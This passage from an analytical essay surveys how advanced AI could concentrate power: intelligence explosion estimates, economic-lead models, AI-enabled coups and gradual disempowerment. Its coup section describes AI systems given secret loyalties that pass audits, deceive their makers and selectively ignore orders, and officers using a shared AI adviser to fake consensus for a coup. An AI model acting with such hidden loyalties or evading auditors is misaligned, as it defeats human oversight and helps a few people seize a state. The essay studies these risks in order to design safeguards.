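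There are good reasons to doubt the numbers. The 90 per cent ranges for two of the three estimates include values below 1, with the lowest at 0.38. The formula also implies infinite progress after about 19 months, which is impossible, so it is least reliable near the end, where the gap is largest. Chan and colleagues mention several further problems:

- The estimates come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so they may credit software with gains that really came from hardware.
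- Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would raise the ratio.
- If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion.
- A training run can take three months or more, however many researchers are waiting for the result.

They conclude that automation has not yet sped up research enough to start an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. This makes a rapidly growing lead a serious possibility, but it doesn't show that one is likely or that only one company would have it.

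### When a lead grows and when it closes

A lead can also grow without an intelligence explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two rival economies that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In the model, imitation and catch-up investment shrink these gaps. But the leader also learns from using AI widely, better AI encourages wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

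The simplest version of the model assumes plenty of hardware. Left alone, the technology gap shrinks at a yearly rate *a* and the gap in use shrinks at a rate *b*. A gap in use adds to the technology gap at a rate *p*, and a technology gap adds to the gap in use at a rate *q*. The lead then grows if

$$pq > ab$$

In one of Sytsma's scenarios, progress stalls and rivals catch up easily, with *a* and *b* both at 0.25, *p* at 0.05 and *q* at 0.1. The lead closes because *pq* (0.005) is less than *ab* (0.0625). In another, *a* and *b* are both 0.2, and *p* and *q* are both 0.9. Here *pq* (0.81) is far greater than *ab* (0.04), so the lead grows, even though a technological lead by itself would fade.

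Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. The gap closed in 20 to 24 per cent of them. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent, depending on how long the leader's head start lasted and how quickly investment adjusted. About 96 per cent of these extreme cases involved AI research that reinforced itself.

These percentages are not forecasts. Sytsma gave several of the quantities very wide ranges because nobody has measured them, and different ranges would have produced different percentages. The model also assumes that AGI can fully replace human workers and that developers can control it.

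The simulations are more useful for comparing causes. Sytsma took the cases that ended in a 100-fold gap and asked what would have happened if the follower had acted once the leader was five times richer. The strongest set of measures, which restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed its building of hardware, prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing research but in only 12 per cent of cases with it. A rival that waited for clear evidence of an intelligence explosion might therefore act too late.

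### Could a company outgrow the world?

A company with far better software would still need machines, factories and land to dominate the economy. Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that the world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it and then doubled its holdings every month would have $512 trillion after nine months.

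Davidson expected physical capital to double only about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would need nine years, and competitors would have plenty of time to match its software, so he judged the scenario unlikely. In a later addition to the essay, he was less sceptical. After a software intelligence explosion, the company could use AI more capable than the first AGI, and might build machines much faster.

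Today's leading developers would also have to stop depending on their suppliers. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic's filing shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Some of the companies it leases from, such as Google, are also its competitors.

Governments are a larger obstacle. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a private company less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government starts with much more military and police power. That government can monitor the company and take control of it by force if necessary. This check fails if officials notice too late or the company has already made itself indispensable to them.

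### Could a country outgrow the world?

A country would have an army, a legal system and a large economy from the start. It might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Suppose an economy produces 25 per cent of the world's output, about the share of the United States, and begins to grow by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. After *t* years, its size relative to the rest of the world is

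$$\frac{25}{75}\left(\frac{1.30}{1.03}\right)^{t}$$

It overtakes the combined output of the rest of the world after 4.7 years and reaches 90 per cent of world output after 14.2 years. Both times depend heavily on the difference between the two growth rates.

| Leader's yearly growth | Everyone else's yearly growth | Years to overtake everyone else | Years to become nine times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
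| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 30% | 20% | 14 | 41 |
| 6.8% | 3% | 30 | 91 |
| 30% | 30% | Never | Never |

The third row uses a RAND estimate that AI agents could raise an economy's growth rate by 3.8 percentage points. That would be a historic boom, but other countries would have decades to respond. A common benchmark for "explosive" growth is 30 per cent. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

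Davidson's own argument doesn't simply assume that the leader grows faster. If AGI and robots can do all the work, a country can invest its output in building more workers, who produce more output. He argues that growth would then speed up as an economy became larger. In his illustration, an economy that starts at size $Y_0$ reaches

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

after a time *t*, where *k* is a constant. Take two countries that follow this path, one twice the size of the other. By the time the larger has grown fivefold, the smaller has grown by only two-thirds, and the larger is six times its size. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, it would still be twice the size.

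#### Trade

Countries that trade with each other grow partly as a single economy, so the countries that produce the other 75 per cent of world output could form a bloc and outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

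No country can make everything it needs, however. American chip designers depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies that if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its share. The leader could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually. But the damage might not be equal. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of its own output while everyone else lost one-third, its share would fall to 43 per cent, and the rest of the world could outgrow it.

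#### Copying and espionage

Davidson is most convinced by a different objection, that other countries can copy discoveries the leader has to make for itself. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly for this reason. To prevent copying, a country would have to stop its companies from selling AI services, robots and chips abroad, and keep out spies and hackers.

Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. AI companies would have strong reasons to resist that effort. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would be most profitable when it directed foreign production. In Davidson's example, an American system tells German workers how to build better robots in German factories, which leaves the new robots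 in Germany. He thinks the effort would most likely come from an American-led alliance that extends its existing restrictions on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized the state might also try it.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that people spy, leak and copy at a human pace, so they would fall behind an economy that AI was transforming within months. This is reasonable for skills and factories, which take time to reproduce. It applies less to the AI itself, because a thief who copied a model's weights would immediately get all the progress that went into it, though they would still need enough chips to run it.

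An alliance might also hesitate to leave its rivals behind because that would set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this fear would deter an alliance, because its members might share an ideology. Within a single country, the government could stop any region or group from breaking away.

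#### Keeping the lead

A country that outgrew the rest of the world could still lose its lead, because others could catch up once it reached technological maturity and had little left to invent. Davidson thinks a country could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it would have to be captured in space. If a country with 90 per cent of world output took 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, it would keep its advantage even after its rivals had matched its technology. It is less clear that a country with 60 per cent of world output could take nearly everything, since the others would have strong reasons to stop it.

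### Physical limits and slow adoption

An economy that grew by 30 per cent a year for 14 years would become 39 times as large. It would need far more energy, minerals and machinery unless it learned to use them much more efficiently. Coefficient Giving argues in a technical note on growth that machines producing more machines make very fast growth possible, but that the rate depends on investment and on whether land, energy or materials run short.

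Computing power may run into such limits first. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3 per cent of the US economy. The leading developers have expanded faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that once they can no longer do that, spending would have to more than double every year for their computing power to quadruple every year. Five doublings would take spending from $1 trillion to $32 trillion a year, roughly the size of the US economy today. Construction also takes time. Sytsma cites estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre.

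These limits slow the leader but can also protect it. A rival that steals a model still needs chips to run it, but new chip factories take years to build, and five American companies already own most of the existing chips.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products as separate processes. Adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned whole factories around electricity.

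If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a short lead in AI would be worth much less. A country that needs ten years to reorganise its hospitals and factories around AI loses little by getting the technology three months late. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, but this doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because that revenue was still only about a thousandth of the world economy. If it kept tripling every year, it would take about six years to match today's world economy, You and Bye calculate, though they don't consider this a reasonable forecast.

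Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker when applied to automated AI research, because an AI company can adopt its own systems without waiting for hospitals, regulators or customers. In a late 2025 article written jointly with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes very rapid progress, they agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about whether and when such systems will arrive.

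### Would rivals let it happen?

A country could dominate the world economy and still be unable to control other countries. North Korea produces less than 0.1 per cent of the world's output, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. A country with 90 per cent of world output would face the same problem with Russia or China unless it could destroy, disable or reliably intercept their nuclear weapons.

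Forethought's note on world government suggests that if the first AGI project went through a large enough intelligence explosion, it might build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. Its governing board would then decide what happened to the world, even if nobody had planned for it to become a government. The note calls these abilities speculative. They also require much more than an economic lead, since a rival with even a few surviving nuclear missiles could destroy major cities.

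Other countries could act before an AI project pulled far ahead. They might threaten war or withhold essential chip-making equipment to get access to the project's model. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to dominance. But these threats work only if rivals can see what the project is doing, and making them could start a war. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive military lead might prompt rivals to attack first.

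Deterrence is also poorly suited to stopping a country that is just growing faster than others. No single month of growth would justify a nuclear threat, and by the time the danger was obvious, the leader might have much better defences. Forethought therefore thinks the leader should share the benefits of AGI widely and give other countries credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. It also favours a coalition of democracies over a single government or company, with an arrangement that expires after a fixed period. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

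## Seizing a state with AI

A country's lead in AI would give great power to whoever governed it. A small group that wanted this power might try to seize the state instead of building a rival to it. Whether AI would help the group depends on what people need to seize a state today, and how much of that AI could provide.

### How coups work today

Officers who stage a coup rarely command enough troops to defeat the rest of the army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how they can still win. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting their colleagues and to end up on the winning side, so each does what they expect the others to do.

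Suppose an officer would lose 2 by joining a coup that fails, 1 by opposing a coup that succeeds, and nothing otherwise. If the officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, joining costs 2(1 − *p*) on average and opposing costs *p*. Joining is the safer choice if

$$2(1-p) < p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

This calculation does not depend on the officer's opinion of the government. An army may defend a government its members dislike, or abandon one they like, because each member expects the others to do the same.

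Plotters therefore try to shape what others expect to happen. A classic tactic is to capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support the coup, and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody objects, the announcement becomes more believable. Another tactic is to gather the top commanders, tell them that they have all agreed to the coup, and see whether anyone speaks up.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the main work on this subject, points out that some successful coups have needed only a few battalions. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. Their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so *p* starts close to zero and a radio announcement would hardly raise it.

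Winning over the army isn't always enough to keep power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power after discontent spread through much of society. It could not run the country without the help of people who no longer wanted to cooperate.

#### Coups and backsliding

An elected leader can reach a similar position gradually. The leader fills the courts and the legislature with supporters and changes the law to weaken the remaining independent institutions, a process political scientists call backsliding. Each step may be legal, and opponents can still sue, campaign and win elections. Backsliding becomes an executive coup when the leader removes the last effective check. Venezuela was a democracy for decades, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, but it is hard to date the change.

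The difference affects which safeguards would work. A rule that AI systems must obey the law could stop a general who orders them to arrest the government, but it would do much less to stop a president who changes the law first.

### How AI could replace human supporters

The Forethought analysis by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argues that AI could let a few people, or even one person, seize a state without persuading anyone else to help. It considers systems that surpass top human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It identifies three features of such systems that would make coups easier.

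The first is that an AI workforce could be loyal to a single leader. A human soldier or official can refuse an illegal order, but an AI system will refuse only if somebody has designed it to. Forethought expects some pressure to make government AI follow the law. But leaders will want obedient systems even if they aren't planning a coup, and they have the authority to give most orders. Designers would have to decide exactly when a machine should disobey. In one of Forethought's examples, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first if they conflict.

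Davidson thinks that robot soldiers programmed simply to obey the US president would violate the intention of the Constitution, but he isn't confident that its text forbids them.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve their owner while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and a government could eventually adopt a disloyal system without knowing it. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their goals, but Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be hard to do this to a prominent model without being noticed. It expects this to become easier as fewer people take part in AI development. Detection methods should improve too, and nobody knows whether detection or concealment will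 improve faster.

The third danger is exclusive access to the strongest systems. The opposition, the courts and the press would find it harder to expose and resist a plot if only a few executives or officials could use the best models. This could happen if one company pulled far ahead, if a government restricted dangerous models for security reasons, or if executives exempted themselves from their own company's controls.

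Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough by itself. He thinks its most obvious use would be to get advice on how to place loyal systems in the army and the government. The dangers also add to one another in other ways. For example, a company leader with a staff of obedient AI systems could create hidden loyalties without human witnesses.

### Three paths and how to stop them

A head of government could act in the open. Davidson imagines a president who rushes autonomous weapons into service during a confrontation with China and insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. Critics warn that this would make a coup possible, but the president has enough supporters to override them. Once the weapons are in use, the president begins to ignore the courts and the legislature. If crowds protest, the president uses the weapons to clear the streets, which human soldiers might have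 refused to do. The president never has to announce a coup, and the strategy is obvious enough that it doesn't require brilliant advice from an AI system.

Safeguards need to be in place before the army deploys the weapons. A legislature could refuse to fund any system that one person alone controls, or require several officers to approve large operations. After deployment, a court could still rule against the president, but there might be nobody to enforce the ruling.

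Military officers could use AI to change what soldiers expect each other to do. In a second scenario from Forethought, the army still consists mostly of people, but nearly all of them rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few senior officers take control of the system and use it to tell everyone at once that the rest of the army already supports a coup. This would have the same effect as Singh's radio announcement, and might be more convincing because soldiers are used to trusting the source. The scenario is weakest in assuming that the army relies on a single system. If units used several independent ones, conflicting advice would warn them that something was wrong.

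The leader of an AI company has no troops and no authority over the state, so this path depends on secrecy. The leader replaces the staff who build AI with obedient AI systems and uses them to make later models secretly loyal to the leader. The government buys those models, or weapons they helped design, and the leader eventually uses them to take over. The takeover might not even be visible. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar suggests the systems could just ignore certain orders and accept others.

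Employees have the first chance to stop the company leader, if separate teams still control different stages of development. Outside auditors have the next chance. Forethought warns that inspecting a model only when the army buys it may be too late, because an earlier generation of disloyal systems could have prepared it to pass the inspection.

### Would it work?

Armies may be slow to replace human soldiers with machines, because they already guard against sabotage and foreign spies, and many officers would oppose a force that one politician could use against them. Forethought replies that military competition will probably overcome this caution, especially in a war, and that plotters would need only part of the army. Davidson suggests that 10 per cent of the machines could be enough if the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

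This reply is convincing only if the army is already largely automated. If machines make up 10 per cent of the army, success still depends on what the human soldiers expect. They might take the machines as a sign that resistance is hopeless, or see them as a small faction they could defeat together.

Competing suppliers could also protect the state. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take over the country it supplied. He thinks this is because the weapons needed soldiers to operate them and armies bought from several companies. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, but governments could keep buying from several companies. He told AXRP that even two independent developers would provide much of the benefit. They could inspect each other's models, or one company's system could control a robot while the other's could shut it down.

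If each supplier's systems have a 10 per cent chance of a hidden loyalty and the risks are independent, the chance that both suppliers' systems have one is only 1 per cent. But the risks may not be independent, because both companies might design their weapons with the same AI model. Training can also pass leanings from one model to another, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. And a second supplier would not protect against a president who openly requires every supplier's machines to obey.

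Company leaders face further obstacles:

- A modern army would use hundreds of different AI systems for different equipment, and it might be very hard to keep secret control of them all.
- Someone might discover the loyalty years later with a better test, if a copy of the model survived.
- The leader could not be sure of the AI. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, argues that a system able to hide its loyalty from auditors might also be deceiving its maker.

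Davidson accepts that fear of the third problem would make some companies hesitate. But he thinks a company could have much better tests than outside auditors, and so could reasonably trust a model that had fooled those auditors. These obstacles help explain why he puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a number he calls "very made up".

#### From a capital to a country, and to the world

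A group that controls the capital still has to run the country. Ghana's officers failed at this, and Davidson replies that future plotters could replace uncooperative people with AI. Replacing them would take far more automation than the coup itself. A few thousand drones might be enough to capture the government district, but the new rulers would also need machines to run the ports, hospitals, power stations and tax offices. Strikes could still bring them down if they acted before such machines existed, but if they waited, they could use AI to replace strikers and watch for resistance.

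Forethought also suggests that a coup in the country with the best AI could give its leaders control of the rest of the world. This would only work if the country could dominate its rivals, which nuclear weapons might prevent. Davidson gives a reason to expect a dictator to try harder than a democracy to dominate other countries. American companies now compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down, and many Americans want good relations with their allies. A dictator could ignore those allies, restrict sales and charge foreigners as much as possible.

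### Who could constrain whom in 2026

A coup by a company leader is less likely if governments can control AI companies, and a coup by a head of government is less likely if companies can limit what governments do with AI. Events in the United States in 2026 provide some evidence on both points.

#### The dispute over military use of Claude

In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused. It insisted that its model Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

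In March the Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received this designation before. The Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and ordered officials to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Department had acted under two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. But the designation under the second law remained in force. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that a Pentagon official insisted the company was still a designated risk.

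On 25 September an appeals court upheld that second designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

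Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, since the court has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive.

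The dispute shows that a large AI company can refuse a government's terms and survive. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But by July, $1 billion was less than 2 per cent of its yearly revenue, and a smaller supplier facing the same loss might have given in.

Forethought had counted contract terms among the safeguards that a government could not remove by itself. The Department could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could stop using Anthropic, and it then needed only one other capable company that would accept the Department's terms. Buying from several companies, as Forethought advises, protects a state against hidden loyalties, but it also makes it easier to replace a company that insists on limits.

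The appeals court's reasoning also makes it harder to get the military AI Forethought wants, which would sometimes refuse orders. Developers have less reason to build it if the government may treat a model's restrictions as a security risk. In April, during a war, the same court had declined to suspend the designation. It described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This fits Forethought's prediction that leaders will face less scrutiny in a crisis.

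The Department was asking for lawful uses, and governments have ordinary reasons to want suppliers that cannot veto military decisions, so none of this is evidence that anyone was planning a coup.

#### The export-control order

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, without any new legislation, to force Anthropic, a leading AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode.

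So an American AI company cannot easily defy its government in public. The order is weaker evidence about a company that plots in secret, because officials can act only against a plot they know about. A developer could also keep using a model internally after withdrawing it from customers. And the government moved a little closer to the exclusive access that worries Forethought when it limited, even briefly, who could use the strongest models.

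#### How much the army and government had automated

The most dangerous ways to seize a state with AI require machines that can act without soldiers or officials, and no country had such a force in 2026. But militaries were already using AI. In the war with Iran, the Maven system, built by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision.

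People could therefore still refuse, which is the check that Forethought fears losing. But 1,000 targets a day averages one every 86 seconds. Even if many people shared the work, each may have had little time to question what the system proposed. An army could keep requiring human approval long after that approval had stopped restraining anyone.

Human officials also still ran ministries, courts and elections. The Department's order to remove Claude suggests it still thought it could replace any one model, although the Department required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. A government that had replaced most of its staff with one company's AI would find it much harder to stop using that company's AI.

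### Safeguards and who controls them

Forethought recommends rules on how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and wider access to the best systems. It wants all three in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems follow the law and refuse to assist a coup | Obedience to one leader | A leader may change the law, or the law may be unclear |
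| No one person commands enough military AI for a coup | Takeover by a president or general | The other commanders may be allies |
| Independent auditors examine models, training data and code | Hidden loyalties | Auditors may have weaker AI than the company |
| Several companies supply military AI | Dependence on one disloyal supplier | Suppliers may share flaws, and a government can drop one that refuses |
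| Staff, auditors and legislators from all major parties can use the best systems | Exclusive access | More people could leak or misuse dangerous abilities |

Forethought would vary access according to the danger. It would make tools for planning and political strategy public wherever possible. People who protect critical computer systems would get advanced hacking tools first, and several government bodies would oversee the use of AI to design weapons. A company's security measures would have to apply to its chief executive as well.

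It also advises against merging a country's AI companies into a single government project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Such a project would leave no equally capable developer to check it. Davidson thinks that a very carefully designed project could still be safer than the present situation, in which few rules constrain companies or the executive. He would prefer several regulated companies to either option.

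#### Could leaders fill the safeguards with allies?

Somebody has to appoint the auditors, choose who gets access and decide what the rules mean. A president who can fill the courts with supporters could fill an AI oversight board with them too. The board might then certify the president's systems as loyal to the constitution and reject those of companies that resist the president. A company's chief executive could do much the same with its internal safety team.

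Forethought discusses a version of this problem in which AI systems must follow a committee's interpretation of their rules. If the committee declared itself the government, the systems would obey. A supreme court lacks this power today because soldiers would ignore a plainly absurd ruling. Forethought suggests that the systems could instead predict what the committee would say if it were acting in good faith, but admits that this is not well defined.

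Spreading the appointments among rival parties and institutions would help more than improving any single board. A leader would have to capture several bodies, and the others would be on guard after each attempt. But leaders who succeed in eroding democracy capture several bodies, one after another, so spreading the appointments would slow them without always stopping them.

Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove some of the safeguards, but argues that even imperfect obstacles could prevent most attempts, because many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance. It also argues that powerful people have a selfish reason to support strong safeguards now, while none of them knows who will later be able to stage a coup. This reason weakens once somebody has a clear lead.

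Filan raises a different objection, that machines that always enforced the law could make a country too stable. The United States began with an illegal rebellion against Britain. If California tried to secede with broad public support but without legal authority, an automated army would need a rule for choosing a side, and the people who wrote that rule might have decided the outcome decades earlier. Davidson agrees that even a careful version of "follow the law" might lock in too much. He suggests AI systems could consider what would be best for everyone in such a crisis, but this would give the machines, and the people who trained them, more discretion, which the rules were meant to limit.

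## Losing human influence without anyone seizing power

Coups need plotters, but people could also lose control of their institutions through millions of separate decisions to use AI because it does a job better or more cheaply. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It doesn't require a sudden leap in AI ability or machines that conspire against people, and every AI system involved could be doing what its user asked. The argument has five steps:

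1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
2. AI can replace that work and thought, so these systems will need people less.
3. Competition punishes companies and countries that keep people involved when AI does better.
4. When people lose influence over one system, they find it harder to keep their influence over the others.
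5. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

History only partly supports the first step, since slave owners depended completely on people they gave no power to. The second step is a claim about technology. Most of the disagreement is about the next two, which are predictions about how companies, governments and voters will behave.

### How the economy, culture and the state could stop needing people

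Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US economic output. Companies produce what people want because people spend their wages on it. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages and with them their influence over production. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe form of this loss. In the milder form, people grow richer but direct an ever smaller share of the economy, while AI-run companies mostly build things for one another. In the more severe form, those companies outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford even necessities.

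A firm whose managers check every decision would lose business to one that lets AI decide. Employers also pay social security contributions for people but not for software. Students have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over, which makes them easier to replace. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow while some tasks still need people, then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would not show that workers were safe.

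The argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. If AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed most cultural material, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But people spread those conversations because they found them interesting, so the example shows AI contributing to a culture that still depended on a human audience.

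States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government might replace them with AI to save money or keep up with its rivals, without intending to escape public control. Elections would continue, but ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. The law might become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI. Voters could still replace the ministers, but the new ones would rely on the same systems.

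These systems might correct each other. For example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on the state for money at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. Companies could also spend their profits on fighting the tax, as the tobacco industry spent decades influencing laws and public attitudes. Redistribution is therefore risky, but it won't necessarily fail. Pensioners in many countries already live largely on state payments, and they keep a lot of political influence because they vote.

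Kulveit and colleagues call the final loss of human influence "effectively irreversible" because people would have lost the means to reverse it, such as strikes, spending power and protest. A country that put people back in charge would also fall behind countries that did not. Reversal would remain physically possible, but nobody would be both willing and able to carry it out. The argument is most convincing if every major power has automated to the same degree. If one powerful country kept people in charge and prospered, others could copy it.

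### When the state no longer lives on wages

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue, like 80,000 Hours, that AI revenue would give governments less reason to invest in ordinary people. They extend the argument to companies and call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

In a hypothetical country with a national income of $1,000 billion, workers receive $600 billion in wages and owners receive $400 billion in profits. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 15 per cent. AI then triples the national income but reduces total wages to $100 billion, while tax rates stay the same. The table shows how this changes the government's finances. It assumes that a school programme costing $6 billion a year raises wages by 4 per cent, and that a general strike stops all production before automation but only human work afterwards.

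| Billions of dollars a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 180 | 30 |
| Tax on profits | 60 | 435 |
| Total revenue | 240 | 465 |
| Government's net gain from the school programme | +1.2 | −4.8 |
| Revenue lost in a one-month general strike | 20 | 2.5 |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of profits move abroad | 6 | 43.5 |

Before automation, the schools pay for themselves, and the government saves money by ending a strike with a $10 billion concession. After automation, the schools lose money, and the same concession costs four times as much as the strike. A threat by AI companies to leave the country becomes about seven times as costly.

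The government also has almost twice as much revenue as before, so it could afford the schools more easily. It has lost a financial reason to build them, but it still has a political reason if it needs votes.

Real governments are far from this position. According to Drago and Laine, corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. They suggest that the intelligence curse will have begun when ordinary countries' revenues look like those of resource states. That sign could be misleading, because Norway relies heavily on oil revenue and still treats its citizens very well.

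Even among dictatorships, resource money has led to very different results. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, but by 2010 only 9 in 1,000 young children died in Oman, while 109 in 1,000 infants died in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from an AI-funded dictator, who could detect plots early and use drones against an uprising. Their argument about dictatorships therefore depends both on a change in tax revenue and on AI making repression much more effective.

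### Collapse, neglect or corporate rule

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different danger, in which many smaller harms could weaken society's ability to recover until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated material has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Society might manage any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to solve.

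The historian Jill Lepore gives a more political account in her 2026 book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*. According to Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'*, the "artificial state" is her term for the digital communications infrastructure that governments and companies use to automate, and ultimately control, public discussion. She traces its growth from the late 1950s, when American political campaigns began to use computerised data. She draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that totalitarianism and automation both make people superfluous.

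Lepore thinks a handful of billionaires, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, steer the artificial state, even though it appears to run itself. She said in a podcast interview, reported in Tech Times UK's *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control* (2026), that the artificial state isn't complete but that companies are building it quickly. She rejects the idea that it is inevitable, and Penguin's summary of her book, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), says that everything destructive its architects have done "can be undone".

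| Account | Main cause | Who holds power at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Competition between companies and between states | Possibly no human | Institutions that work but no longer serve people |
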